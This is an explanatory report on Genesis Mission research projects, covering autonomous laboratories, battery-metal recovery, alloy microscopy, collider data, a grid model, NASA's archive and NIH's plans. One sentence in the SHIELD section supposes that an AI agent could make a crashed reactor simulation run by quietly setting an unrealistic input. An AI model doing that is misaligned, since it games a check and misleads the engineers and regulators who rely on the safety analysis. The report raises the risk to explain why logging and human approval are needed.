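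The slides also show how one Phase II team prepared its application. The team planned to spend $3 million to $4 million a year and to give none of it to companies, although NVIDIA was a partner. It cited FemtoMind as proof that it was ready, and reported that DOE programme managers had agreed. One had apparently told the team that the call's sentence about critical slowing down "is there for you guys". DOE's policy, however, was not to advise applicants on how competitive they were. The slides are only the team's account, and the conversations may have preceded the call's opening. MIT expected other groups to compete for the lead.

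DOE is funding a second project on the same bottleneck, critical slowing down. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory, Norman Christ of Columbia University leads this small Phase I project. He was also on MIT's proposed team. The two groups may divide the work sensibly, but DOE will need to distinguish between their results when it judges whether the smaller project deserves more money.

### Chips for extreme conditions

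Fermilab's AXESS project is about designing custom chips that work in intense radiation or extreme cold, for example inside particle detectors or next to quantum processors. Engineers start with a specification, draw a circuit, simulate it, lay out its parts and test the layout in software. When a test fails, they change the design.

Chips for extreme conditions take longer to design. Commercial design software relies on models of how transistors behave at ordinary temperatures, but transistors switch differently near absolute zero, and radiation can damage them or flip stored bits. Engineers therefore often have to measure transistors and build their own models before they can trust a simulation.

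Fermilab wants to use AI to cut the design process "from months to minutes". It has long experience with such chips, but its description of AXESS gives no measured speedup, so there is much less public evidence for this project than for the SPARC or MIT projects. Even if the team succeeds, manufacturing and testing a new chip can take months. The larger benefit may be that engineers could compare many more designs before choosing one to make. They would still need to check that design thoroughly, since fixing a mistake in a finished chip usually means manufacturing it again.

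## Projects in which AI plans and runs experiments

The Department of Energy (DOE) counts autonomous laboratories, where software picks the experiments and robots run them, among its national challenges. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) listed autonomous experiments as an example of AI advantage in slides about the competition. Two first-round projects, on battery recycling and alloy development, automate only part of this process. Researchers still pick and run the experiments in the battery project, and the alloy team has not announced any robots.

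### How the loop works

Suppose chemists want to extract cobalt from a solution and can vary the acidity, the temperature and the amount of one chemical. With ten settings for each, there are 1,000 possible recipes, too many to test by hand. An autonomous laboratory would search them like this:

1. A model predicts how pure the cobalt from each recipe will be and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
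2. A picking rule uses both numbers to choose the next recipe.
3. Robots mix the chemicals and prepare the sample.
4. Instruments measure the sample, and software converts the readings into a purity.
5. The model learns from the result, and the loop starts again.

This method is usually called Bayesian optimisation. It often uses a fairly simple statistical model that can learn from a few dozen results. Large language models do other jobs, such as reading papers, suggesting which chemicals to try and writing instructions for the robots.

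### Choosing between a promising sample and an uncertain one

One common picking rule gives each recipe a score:

score = predicted purity + k × uncertainty

The number k sets how much the laboratory values exploring. The table shows three recipes, with purity in percent:

| Recipe | Predicted purity | Uncertainty | Score if k = 0.5 | Score if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 2 | 81 | 84 |
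| B | 72 | 8 | 76 | 88 |
| C | 65 | 4 | 67 | 73 |

If k is 0.5, the rule picks recipe A, which has the best prediction. If k is 2, it picks B, because the model's prediction for B is very uncertain and the recipe could turn out much better than predicted. The rule doesn't pick C at either value of k.

Suppose k is 2, and the laboratory tests B and measures a purity of 78 percent, with an error of 3 points. The model combines this with its earlier prediction and gives more weight to whichever is more certain:

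new prediction = (72/8² + 78/3²) / (1/8² + 1/3²) ≈ 77.3

new uncertainty = 1 / √(1/8² + 1/3²) ≈ 2.8

The score for B falls from 88 to about 83, so the rule picks A next. In practice the model would also revise its predictions for recipes similar to B.

If k is too low, the laboratory may keep refining the first decent recipe it finds, and if k is too high, it wastes time on poor ones. Exploring can improve a model's predictions. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) says the team at its robotic plant laboratory made predictions of plant growth more than 30 percent more accurate by aiming experiments at gaps in what its models could predict.

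### Recovering metals from old batteries

SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, which Stanford runs for DOE, leads a nine-month project to recover cobalt, nickel and manganese from spent lithium-ion batteries. An electric car battery contains tens of pounds of such metals, according to *SLAC to lead Genesis Mission AI project to recover critical metals* (Anderson, 2026).

SLAC's partner is the University of Southern California (USC), where the materials scientist Jayakanth Ravichandran leads the work. USC lists itself as a subawardee, so it will receive its share of the money through SLAC. The other senior researchers work at the battery and catalysis centres that SLAC runs with Stanford. SLAC has not named a company partner, and the Phase I rules did not require one.

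#### Separating cobalt from nickel

Recyclers shred old batteries into a powder called black mass, which contains lithium, cobalt, nickel, manganese, aluminium and graphite. They usually need high temperatures and strong acids to extract the metals, and they recover some better than others, according to Rice University's *Plasma and lemon juice*.

Once the metals are dissolved, recyclers have to separate them. Cobalt and nickel are especially hard to separate because they are neighbours in the periodic table and behave similarly in water.

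One method is solvent extraction. Workers stir the solution with an oily liquid containing a molecule that binds cobalt more strongly than nickel. At the right acidity, most of the cobalt moves into the oil and most of the nickel stays in the water. After the two liquids settle into layers, the workers drain off the water. They then wash the cobalt out of the oil with stronger acid, and can repeat these steps to get a purer product.

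The result depends on the binding molecule, the acidity, the temperature and the proportions of the two liquids, so finding a good combination takes a lot of trial and error. SLAC has not said it will use this method. GovCIO Media & Research's *What Battery Recycling Could Tell Us About AI’s Role in Experimentation* describes it as one approach, and the AI agents may suggest others.

#### What the agents do

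Some of the agents search scientific papers and datasets, including those on the American Science Cloud, and others develop hypotheses about how to separate the metals. They are meant to draw on fields as far apart as biochemistry and geology. A battery chemist might not know, for instance, that some bacteria make proteins that bind nickel selectively.

The researchers choose which proposed experiments to run, carry them out and report the results to the agents, which refine their proposals. Ahamed Irshad Maniyanganam, who leads the project, told GovCIO Media & Research that his team would need only a limited number of experiments instead of thousands because the AI would do the others. He presumably meant that the agents would use published data and calculations to rule out poor options, since they cannot mix chemicals.

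Human control lets an experienced chemist reject dangerous or pointless suggestions, but it also slows the loop. The team plans only "several" rounds in nine months, so the agents will have few new results to learn from. If the project succeeds, it may be hard to tell how much the agents contributed and how much the chemists did by choosing among their ideas.

#### What X-rays could add

SLAC has some of the world's most powerful X-ray facilities but did not mention X-rays when it announced the battery project. The team can measure purity with ordinary laboratory instruments. X-rays would be more useful for finding out why one recipe works better than another.

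In X-ray absorption spectroscopy, scientists vary the energy of the X-rays and record how strongly a sample absorbs them. Each element starts to absorb strongly at a characteristic energy. Small shifts in that energy reveal the element's chemical state, and finer patterns in the absorption show which atoms surround it. A chemist could use the technique to check whether the cobalt in a solution has attached to the binding molecule or is still surrounded by water.

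Interpreting the patterns takes an expert, according to *Toward Intelligent X-ray Spectroscopy*, a conference talk about automating the work with AI agents. Stanford University reported in June that SLAC is already working on a related problem through the ISAAC project, which uses agents to combine X-ray and neutron data on catalysts with theory and published research.

SLAC also leads a project on closed-loop experiments with catalysts. Berkeley Lab, a partner in the project, lists it under the autonomous laboratories challenge. In July, SLAC said it would lead only the battery project, so the catalyst project may be one of the six small ones that DOE added in October.

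#### How hard is 80 percent?

The team aims to recover its target metals at a purity of at least 80 percent and to compare its approach with conventional literature searches and recovery methods. The purity target is harder to reach for some metals and batteries than for others. One common type of battery contains nickel, manganese and cobalt atoms in a ratio of 8:1:1, so if only these three metals are counted, the dissolved battery is 80 percent nickel before any separation.

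Cobalt is much harder to purify because the mixture contains eight times as much nickel. A process that captured 90 percent of the cobalt, 10 percent of the nickel and no manganese would collect nine cobalt atoms and eight nickel atoms from every 100 atoms of the three metals. The product would be only 53 percent cobalt. To reach 80 percent, the process would have to capture less than 3 percent of the nickel.

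Purity also does not measure yield, the share of the metal that the process recovers. A process that produced very pure cobalt but left most of the cobalt behind would be of little use. SLAC's announcement sets no yield target. Rice researchers recovered almost 95 percent of the metals from black mass with a plasma treatment and citric acid, but that yield does not show how well they separated the metals from one another.

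Battery makers generally need materials that are more than 99 percent pure, so reaching 80 percent purity would give SLAC a promising route but not a finished recycling process. That is a reasonable result for a nine-month project.

### Florida's search for stronger alloys

The University of Florida leads a project on alloys for aircraft, power plants and nuclear equipment. A jet engine can use less fuel if it runs hotter, but its parts must stay strong at the higher temperature. The system the researchers describe is mainly software for interpreting experiments that people carry out, although the university's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission grant to UF-led team* (2026) calls the planned system an autonomous platform.

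Their main instrument is the electron microscope, which sends a beam of electrons through a very thin slice of metal. The scattered electrons form a diffraction pattern that shows how the atoms are arranged, and other signals show which elements are present. The researchers also plan in situ experiments, in which they might heat or stretch the metal inside the microscope and watch it change.

These experiments produce terabytes of data. For example, the microscope might record a pattern of 256 by 256 pixels at each of 512 by 512 points on the sample. At two bytes per pixel, one scan would take up about 34 gigabytes, and 30 scans of a changing sample would take up about a terabyte. The team will use the university's supercomputer, HiPerGator, to help process the data, so it may depend less than other teams on DOE's unfinished platform.

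The researchers call their approach a closed loop because the AI is meant to connect the experiments with physics-based models. For example, if a metal deforms faster than a model predicted, they could correct the model and use it to choose the next test or alloy.

Interpreting the data now typically takes weeks, and the team expects to do it more than 100 times faster. If it takes two working weeks, or 80 hours, a hundredfold speedup would cut it to 48 minutes. The researchers could then plan another test the same day, but they could not adjust a test that lasts only a few minutes while it is running. The "real-time" interpretation they want may therefore require a larger speedup. They would also still need to make each new alloy and cut it into thin slices.

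Doug Spearot, a mechanical engineer, leads the project, and Ravit Silverstein leads the materials experiments. The partners are the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Thermo Fisher Scientific, a major manufacturer of electron microscopes. If the software works, Thermo Fisher could offer it to other laboratories with its microscopes. The team also wants to make the software available at DOE's research facilities.

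The university has not published the project's budget. As a Phase I project, it should receive between $500,000 and $750,000, shared among all the partners. In July, the University at Buffalo (2026) was also waiting for exact figures, but expected more than $1 million from three awards, including one for CLEAR-AI, a closed-loop system for developing catalysts.

### What earlier autonomous laboratories achieved

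The best-known dispute over an autonomous laboratory concerns A-Lab at Berkeley Lab, where robots mix and heat powders to make new compounds. Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* in November 2023 that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Software suggested the recipes and identified the products from X-ray diffraction data.

A group led by Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and Robert Palgrave of University College London re-examined the results and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found the automated X-ray analysis unreliable. They also argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share positions in the crystal, whereas A-Lab's software had assumed that each element had its own position. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley work, accepted that a person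 could analyse the X-ray patterns better but defended the laboratory as a demonstration of autonomous synthesis.

The robots did make the samples, but critics mainly objected to the claims about what the samples were. A laboratory that misidentifies its products can appear very productive, and its software will then learn from the wrong identifications.

#### Metals from waste in 2026

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has published more recent evidence on a problem similar to SLAC's. Its system, CICERO, combines AI agents with a robot that handles liquids. *Agentic workflow enables the recovery of critical materials from complex feedstocks* (Ritchhart, Allec and colleagues, 2026) describes using CICERO to recover metals from wastewater and magnets by precipitation, in which a chemical turns one dissolved metal into a solid while the others stay in solution.

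The agents first read an analysis of the waste and decided which metals were worth recovering. They then proposed a method and wrote a program for the robot, which tested 96 samples at a time. After an instrument measured the products, the team could use Bayesian optimisation to plan another round.

| Source | Metal recovered | Purity | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas wastewater | Magnesium | 99.4% | 86% |
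| Samarium–cobalt magnets | Samarium | 85% after one round | over 92% after two rounds |
| Neodymium magnets | Neodymium and praseodymium together | over 99% | 93% |

The samarium experiments are the best test of the loop because they were the only ones that used Bayesian optimisation. The top 15 percent of samples had a purity of at least about 40 percent in the first round and at least 89 percent in the second. For magnesium, the first 96 samples were enough.

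PNNL's *AI Speeds Selective and High-Yield Recovery of Critical Minerals from Industrial Waste* (2026) says such work takes days instead of the months or years needed for manual experiments. Some of the time saved comes from the robot, which a chemist could use without AI agents. The researchers were also optimising fairly simple, known chemistry rather than trying to discover new methods. Within those limits the results are strong, and the magnesium recovery worked about as well at a thousand times the volume.

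People still moved samples between instruments, pressed buttons in the instruments' software and corrected some of the agents' plans. All the agents used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, so newer models might need fewer corrections.

CICERO's success is encouraging for SLAC, though cobalt is harder to separate from nickel than from samarium. SLAC's researchers will run their experiments themselves, so they are unlikely to test recipes as quickly as PNNL's robot.

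#### What other Genesis teams plan

Berkeley Lab is using A-Lab again in a first-round project. A team of AI agents will propose materials, test them in A-Lab and refine its ideas after each set of tests. Berkeley Lab says the system could speed up scientific reasoning and discovery a hundredfold. After the 2023 dispute, the project's results will be more convincing if outside specialists confirm what the robots have made.

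Robots also need detailed instructions for each task, which programmers usually have to write. A team at Carnegie Mellon University wants AI to write these instructions for increasingly complex laboratory work. The team will develop the method in its own automated laboratory and test it at Argonne and Lawrence Livermore, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Connecting autonomous laboratories to speed scientific advancement*. The National Science Foundation is separately funding a network of laboratories that researchers can program remotely.

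Some teams are applying a similar loop to simulations, which don't need robots. In a project on underground rock fractures, Stanford (2026) plans to have agents run simulations, check the results against the laws of physics and refer uncertain cases to human experts. This can be much faster than running the loop in a laboratory, but the results can only be as accurate as the simulations.

### How these loops fail

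Bad measurements are especially harmful in an autonomous laboratory because each one can influence the choice of later experiments. The laboratory can detect them by including samples of known composition. If a sample known to be 90 percent pure suddenly measures 80 percent, the instrument probably needs attention. Checking important results with a second method can also reveal errors, including the kind of misidentification that A-Lab's critics described.

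Other mistakes are more mundane. The PNNL researchers had to correct the maximum concentration of one chemical, tell the robot where its waste bin was and stop it from handling volumes too small to measure precisely. Inaccurate volumes are more dangerous than a missing bin because they are harder to notice. The robot may finish the experiment and produce numbers that look normal.

Agents that start with a poor hypothesis may also spend every round improving a second-rate method. Ritchhart and colleagues warn that agents may find it hard to reason their way out of such a narrow search. The search may be too narrow if results stop improving or the best recipes lie at the edge of the permitted range. If the purest samples all come from the highest temperature allowed, for example, a higher one might work better. The PNNL team suggests letting the agents reconsider their target and hypothesis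 after each round.

Some results look good only by chance. Suppose all 96 samples in a batch have a true purity of 75 percent, and the measurements have a typical random error of 5 percentage points. The highest measurement will be about 87 percent. A team that reported only this result would claim to have passed an 80 percent target that none of its samples had met. Repeating the best recipes several times would expose the error.

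PNNL's researchers tested each of eight recipes 12 times in their wastewater experiment. Results for the same recipe typically varied by 4 to 7.6 percent, and two of the 96 samples were clear outliers. The results were fairly consistent, but they varied enough that a single result slightly above a target would be weak evidence that the target had been met.

A method may work on one robot and fail on another. The Department of Energy is funding four testbeds to address this and related problems, according to its announcement, *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026). Brookhaven's project, DART, will build a verified "failure atlas" and check whether experiments produce scientifically valid results as well as whether the robot completes its movements. Argonne will test whether robots' skills improve with use and carry over to other instruments.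 Oak Ridge is developing tests that other laboratories can rerun independently, and SLAC will test autonomous experiments at X-ray and electron facilities, where some decisions must be made within microseconds.

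## The projects at Caltech, Brookhaven and Texas A&M

The California Institute of Technology (Caltech), Brookhaven National Laboratory and Texas A&M University lead 14 projects between them. Only a few use AI to run experiments, as an autonomous laboratory does. Researchers on other projects want AI to manage data from particle colliders, plan the power grid or prepare safety reports for nuclear reactors.

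Caltech is a small private university, and Texas A&M is a large public one. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns Brookhaven, on Long Island, New York, and Stony Brook University runs it with the research organisation Battelle.

| Institution | Small projects led | Total for small projects | Large projects led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 2 | $1 million to $1.5 million | none |
| Brookhaven | 7 | nearly $5 million | 1, for $14.2 million |
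| Texas A&M | 4 | $2 million to $3 million | none |

The small projects last about nine months, and the totals include the partners' shares. The figures for the two universities are the number of projects multiplied by DOE's range of $500,000 to $750,000 per project. Brookhaven's figure is an estimate by Hendrik Hamann, the laboratory's chief AI scientist for innovation, science and security. The laboratory still had to negotiate the final amount, according to *Brookhaven National Lab awarded nearly $5M in federal funds for AI research* (Ocasio, 2026).

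### Caltech's electrochemical refinery

The chemist Theo Agapie leads a project on electrochemistry, which uses an electric current to drive chemical reactions. His team will start with reactions that turn carbon dioxide into ethanol or ethylene, the raw material for polyethylene plastic.

These reactions can use a lot of electricity. Making one molecule of ethylene takes 12 electrons. At an assumed 3 volts, and if every electron goes into ethylene, a kilogram takes about 34 kilowatt-hours. That costs about $1.70 at five cents per kilowatt-hour. If half the electrons make hydrogen or other by-products instead, the cost doubles.

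Chemists can reduce this waste by changing the gases, the operating conditions or the electrolyte, the material that carries charge between the electrodes. Caltech says there are more than 10 billion possible combinations. Testing them all at 100 experiments a day would take about 270,000 years. The conventional approach is trial and error, according to *Powering American Science* (2026), an article by LILA, the company supplying the project's AI.

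Caltech already has a partly automated device for studying how gases react at an electrode. The team plans to develop it as follows:

1. A Caltech group led by Joel Haber automates the device further.
2. LILA trains a machine-learning algorithm on the device's existing carbon dioxide data.
3. The algorithm chooses the next experiment and sends instructions to the device.
4. The researchers extend the method to other starting materials, including nitrogen and sulfur compounds.

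Caltech expects the algorithm to do the last two steps "eventually", so the team may not finish them in nine months. The existing data should help at first but may be of little use for nitrogen and sulfur.

LILA's goal is to show that an AI agent can beat trial and error at finding a process that is selective, efficient and durable. Measuring durability takes a long time. If one test takes 100 hours, a single device can run only about 65 tests in nine months, however good the algorithm is. For a fair comparison, chemists working without the algorithm should use the same automated device.

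### Caltech's microbes

Victoria Orphan leads Caltech's other project, on how microbes behave outside the laboratory. Biologists now predict this almost entirely from the genes in a sample. These predictions are often poor because a microbe's behaviour can also depend on its neighbours and surroundings. Many important microbes cannot grow in a laboratory, so biologists cannot simply test the predictions there.

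Orphan's group studies a partnership between bacteria and archaea, single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but belong to a separate branch of life. Together they consume methane in places without oxygen. They pass electrons from cell to cell through a conductive material, and both gain energy. A list of genes may show that two species are capable of this, but not whether they are close enough to do it.

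The team wants to model the whole community over time. Dayhoff Labs, a company, will use AI to improve the gene annotations, the labels that describe what each gene probably does. Modellers at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Georgia are also on the team. If the AI mislabels a gene, the model may include a reaction that the microbe cannot perform, and the error could be hard to notice. A good test would be to predict the behaviour of a community that the researchers did not use to build the model.

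Caltech also mentions several projects led elsewhere that include its faculty, on subjects from new physics to network traffic, but does not name them.

### Brookhaven and the data from colliders

Particle colliders can produce far more data than anyone can store. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second. If a detector saved one megabyte each time, it would fill 40 terabytes every second. Electronics therefore have to discard most of the data almost immediately.

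Conventional filters keep collisions with features physicists specified in advance, so they may permanently discard evidence of an unexpected particle. An AI filter could learn what ordinary collisions look like and flag unusual ones. The University of Colorado leads a project of this kind for CMS, one of the collider's detectors, and Purdue University leads one on data from the future Electron-Ion Collider, according to Fermilab (2026), a partner in both.

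Such a filter must rarely be wrong. If it mistakenly flagged one crossing in 10,000, it would save 4,000 ordinary ones every second. Physicists would also need to keep a random sample of the rejected data to find out what they were losing.

Brookhaven is building the Electron-Ion Collider, and one of its projects concerns the computing systems for both colliders. The laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab Awarded 7 Genesis Mission Projects* lists the project's aims as handling growing volumes of data, reducing operators' workload and speeding up discoveries. For example, AI could predict which data the physicists will need and copy it to the right computing centre in advance. Until the new collider starts running, the researchers will have to test their methods for it on simulations or data from other machines.

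Brookhaven is also a partner in at least four projects on foundation models for particle physics. A detector records points along a particle's path, and software joins them into a track. Physicists often have to adapt this software to each detector, so a model that worked on several could save a lot of effort. Lawrence Livermore and MIT both plan to extend the same existing model. William & Mary, a university in Virginia, leads another of these projects, with SLAC and Jefferson Lab also as partners (William & Mary, 2026).

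### Steering accelerators and clouds

Another Brookhaven team is building digital twins of particle accelerators to help keep the machines running reliably.

Small disturbances can matter a great deal in an accelerator. Many accelerators push particles along with superconducting cavities, metal chambers that contain an oscillating electromagnetic field. Each cavity responds strongly only within a narrow range of frequencies, and slight vibrations or pressure changes can shift that range. In a simplified case without a beam, the power needed to maintain the field is

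power = P × [1 + (d/h)²]

where P is the power needed at the ideal frequency, d is the drift from that frequency and h is half the width of the range. If the drift equals h, the cavity needs twice the power, and if it equals 2h, five times.

Fermilab leads a separate project to control this drift with AI, and names the Electron-Ion Collider among the machines that need it. Fermilab expects the AI to lower operating costs and make amplifiers last longer. A twin that learns from live data could also learn from a faulty sensor, so operators would need to limit the changes it can make.

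A third Brookhaven project uses AI to control a cloud chamber, in which scientists create artificial clouds. Weather and climate models divide the atmosphere into blocks often kilometres wide. They cannot follow individual droplets, so they approximate how droplets form and grow. Scientists can check these approximations in a chamber if they can produce the right conditions and keep them steady, which Brookhaven wants the AI to do.

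The partners are Michigan Technological University, Columbia, Stony Brook and Quantum Computing, Inc., according to the Department of Energy. Michigan Tech leads its own cloud-chamber project with Brookhaven as a partner, which may help the two teams compare results.

Brookhaven's other four small projects deal with chip design, quantum sensors, AI agents that propose hypotheses, and ways to connect separate AI models.

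A project at Johns Hopkins University, with Brookhaven National Laboratory as a partner, uses AI to write physics software and verify that it is correct. Caltech, Brookhaven and Texas A&M do not lead any work of this kind. Brookhaven lists the project as "neuro-symbolic", a term for methods that combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. For instance, a neural network might write a simulation, and a rule-based program might check that the code never creates energy from nothing. This could catch programming errors, but it would not reveal whether the scientists had chosen the wrong equations.

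### A billion simulations of the power grid

Brookhaven's largest project is a three-year effort to build a foundation model of the electric grid, described in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* (2026). The project does not depend on the lab's big instruments. Brookhaven will receive $3.9 million of the $14.2 million, and the rest will go to its partners, which include the National Laboratory of the Rockies, MIT, Cornell and the equipment maker GE Vernova.

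Before a utility connects a large new customer such as a data centre, engineers must check that the grid can cope if equipment fails. They normally solve a large set of equations for each case. In a region with 1,000 power lines, any of 499,500 pairs could fail together, and checking each pair under 2,000 combinations of weather and demand would take almost a billion simulations, so engineers usually study only a selection of cases.

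The team wants its model to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, or about 11,600 a second. An error rate of one in 1,000 would give a million wrong results. Engineers could recheck the riskiest cases with conventional software. They would also need to check some that the model rated safe, because a missed danger could cause a blackout.

The grid project may also be the one missing from DOE's count. DOE listed 278 projects in July and 18 in October, and adding the grid project, announced on 1 September, gives the official total of 297. This holds only if the grid project is not also one of the 12 large projects that DOE called "newly selected" in October. If it is separate and DOE pays for it in equal yearly instalments, it adds about $4.7 million to the estimated first-year cost of $267 million, and the total still fits within the money DOE offered in March.

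### How Texas A&M joined

Texas A&M University (2026) announced in July that it had "joined the Genesis Mission" after DOE selected four of its projects. It did not mention the Genesis Mission Consortium, which was then only beginning to admit universities. The university therefore joined by winning awards, although it may have become a consortium member since.

Two of the four projects concern critical minerals. Kung-Hui Chu's team will combine data on microbes, water and rocks to find places where microbes could help extract minerals. Nicholas Perez's team will use geological and satellite data to look for rare earth deposits in Texas, Colorado and the Southwest. Its model will learn from known deposits, which may be difficult because places with no known deposits may not have been explored.

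Jonas Karthein's project has little data to train a model on, almost the opposite of the problem in Brookhaven's collider work. He and partners including Argonne are developing digital twins for precision experiments on rare isotopes, unstable forms of atoms that can reveal how stars make the elements. Texas A&M University quotes him as saying that a facility for these experiments runs only a few hundred experimental campaigns in its lifetime, each with "a handful of datasets". For example, 300 campaigns with five datasets each would give a model 1,500 examples. A digital twin can make up for some of the missing data by building in known physics. The team hopes to spend less of the expensive beam time on setting up experiments and more on measurements.

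### SHIELD and the paperwork for reactors

Texas A&M has published the most detail about SHIELD, a project led by the nuclear engineer Yang Liu. SHIELD is meant to speed up the safety analysis and document preparation that a company needs to license a reactor.

Engineers now move much of this information by hand. To study a pump failure, for example, they might copy values from the design into a safety program, run it, check the temperatures and write up the results. If the design changes, they may have to repeat the work.

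*Data science lab receives Genesis Mission grant award from Department of Energy* (Texas A&M Institute of Data Science, 2026) describes how SHIELD would connect these steps. The software finds technical references, prepares and runs simulations, diagnoses errors and drafts a report. It also logs every action, and engineers must approve each important step.

Those approvals matter because a simulation that runs is not necessarily correct. If a simulation crashes, an AI agent could get it working by changing an input to a value the real reactor would never have. An engineer who sees only the finished report might miss the change, but the log would show it. Engineers will need time to read the log, which will reduce the time saved.

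Liu's team will test SHIELD at Oklo, on safety analyses for reactors cooled by liquid sodium, and at Westinghouse, on studies of how heat affects the strength of structures. The team expects to cut the time for repetitive tasks by at least 50 percent and the overall time for safety analysis and licensing work by about 30 percent.

If the team halves the time for repetitive tasks and saves none elsewhere, those tasks must account for 60 percent of the total to give a 30 percent saving. The team therefore needs to measure how engineers at both companies spend their time before they start using SHIELD.

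SHIELD overlaps with Prometheus, the $60 million nuclear project, which also includes Oklo and Westinghouse. A doctoral student supported by Liu's laboratory interned on Prometheus in the summer of 2026. SHIELD has at most about an eightieth of Prometheus's funding, but it can test one part of the licensing problem in more detail.

### Who does what in a mixed team

In the Caltech refinery team, Caltech provides the chemical problem, the automated device and the existing data. LILA develops the algorithm that chooses the experiments. Adam Weber of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory builds digital twins of the electrochemical systems, which could help rule out poor choices before the device tests them.

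Texas A&M develops the AI, and Oklo and Westinghouse provide reactor analyses on which to test it. Shuiwang Ji, a computer scientist at the university, is adapting open-source models so that the companies can run SHIELD securely on their own systems. Of the national laboratories, Berkeley Lab supplies modelling expertise to Caltech, while Brookhaven leads the grid project and gives most of the money to its partners.

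John Gregoire, one of the Caltech researchers on the refinery project, is on leave from the university to serve as LILA's chief autonomous science officer. His ties to both institutions should make it easier to connect the algorithm to the device. But LILA has a commercial interest in showing that its AI outperforms conventional methods, so someone without ties to the company should check the comparison.

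LILA is also working on two other Genesis projects, one on making polyethylene from waste carbon and one on semiconductors. It may be able to use what it learns from each project to improve its AI for the others. Caltech could benefit from this too, but only if its agreement with LILA lets the researchers keep using the algorithm after the nine months end.

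## What NASA and the other agencies bring

The Department of Energy (DOE) alone is paying for the 278 projects, but since July 2026 the Genesis Mission has also included NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and other agencies. They offer data, laboratories and research grants, and their scientists gain access to DOE's supercomputers and AI tools. Much of what they offer existed before the mission.

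The White House counts more than 15 agencies, while FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) and UIDP give 20. Both figures can be right, depending on what counts as an agency. DOE's July list of challenges names 12 departments and independent agencies as contributors, but counting their parts separately, such as NIH within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), would take the total past 15.

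### How 26 challenges became 33

The Department of Energy's February list had 26 challenges, and the July list has 33. Of the original challenges, 22 remain, some of them broader than before. The one on buildings, for instance, now also covers roads, bridges and ports, because the Department of Transportation joined it. DOE appears to have merged the other four, all on nuclear weapons research and production, into one. The remaining ten are new:

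- four on health: chronic disease, childhood cancer, drug discovery and veterans' care
- two on biology: predicting how living things behave, and detecting biological threats
- two from NASA: analysing its archive, and building and operating spacecraft
- one on designing weapon parts
- one on checking the software behind national security and critical infrastructure

The White House named only 18 challenges in its July announcement. One of them, on natural resources, is not on the longer list, so the two lists together contain 34 different challenges.

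DOE had written its call for applications in March, so none of the 278 teams could apply to work on the new challenges. Some projects, such as Caltech's work on communities of microbes, may still help with those challenges.

### NASA's archive

NASA has more than 150 petabytes (150 million gigabytes) of data from telescopes, satellites, planetary missions and aeronautics research. Scientists have already found planets in data they thought they had fully analysed, and NASA hopes AI will find more.

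NASA also wants AI to combine observations from different missions. For example, a telescope might record an eruption on the Sun two days before a satellite near Earth measures a magnetic disturbance. A model trained on many such pairs could help forecast space weather, which can damage satellites and disrupt power grids.

NASA already publishes much of its science data and has experience building foundation models, so the main new element is the partnership with DOE. The plans are at an early stage. In its July announcement, NASA said it was "exploring" how it could support the mission and gave no schedule, list of projects or new rules on who may use the data.

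#### What "physics-informed" means

An ordinary neural network learns only from examples, so its predictions may be physically impossible. A physics-informed model also takes account of known laws. One common method is to add a penalty during training:

total error = data error + λ × physics error

Suppose scientists want a model to map the magnetic field around the Earth, but satellites have measured it only along their orbits. The data error is the difference between the model's map and the measurements. The physics error measures how badly the map breaks the law that as much magnetic field must enter any region of space as leaves it. The scientists choose λ, which sets how much the law counts.

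| Map | Data error | Physics error | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Without the penalty, training would favour map A, which matches the measurements more closely, but with λ set to 1 it would favour map B. Map B is probably closer to the truth, because real measurements contain noise and A may match that noise only by violating the law. The law also limits what the field can look like between the orbits, where there are no measurements.

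This method could hide unexpected discoveries. The law in this example has no known exceptions, but many equations in space science are approximations, and a heavy penalty for breaking one could make a model smooth out real departures from it. Scientists therefore need to look closely where the data and the equations disagree.

#### What NASA gains from DOE

NASA has its own supercomputers, but DOE's largest are far more powerful, which matters for training big models on many kinds of data. Transferring NASA's entire archive over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take almost 140 days, so NASA will probably send only selected datasets.

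NASA's second challenge is mostly about engineering. The Department of Energy's *Ensuring American Space Superiority* lists more efficient propulsion, processors for extreme environments and a Moon base among the possible uses. NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman said at the July summit that moving beyond chemical rockets would be part of the agency's strategy, FedScoop reported.

DOE can also contribute materials science methods such as MALA, software that Sandia National Laboratories developed with the Center for Advanced Systems Understanding to predict how electrons behave in a material. The standard method is practical for only a few hundred atoms. MALA has handled more than 100,000, and for 2,000 atoms it was over 5,000 times faster, according to DOE. MALA predates the mission and won an award in 2023, but DOE plans to include it in the Genesis Mission Platform, where NASA engineers could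 use it to study materials for spacecraft.

### The Bio Genesis Mission

NIH, the government's largest funder of research outside defence, calls its part the Bio Genesis Mission. It covers six challenges:

| Challenge | What AI would do | On DOE's February list? |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic disease | Look for causes in health, genetic and chemical data | No |
| Childhood cancer | Learn from small groups of patients at many hospitals | No |
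| Drug discovery | Find new uses for existing drugs and design new ones | No |
| Living systems | Predict the behaviour of cells and organisms | No |
| Biological threats | Detect unfamiliar pathogens and trace their origin | No |
| Biology for industry | Improve the production of fuels, chemicals and materials | Yes, in an earlier form |

NIH was already funding research in these areas, and its $1.2 billion contribution includes existing grants. In July it had not yet announced competitions specifically for the Bio Genesis Mission.

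NIH aims to double the pace of biomedical innovation within five to ten years, according to its web page *Bio Genesis Mission*. Director Jay Bhattacharya described the goal differently in NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026), where he wrote of halving the time a discovery takes to reach patients, within ten years.

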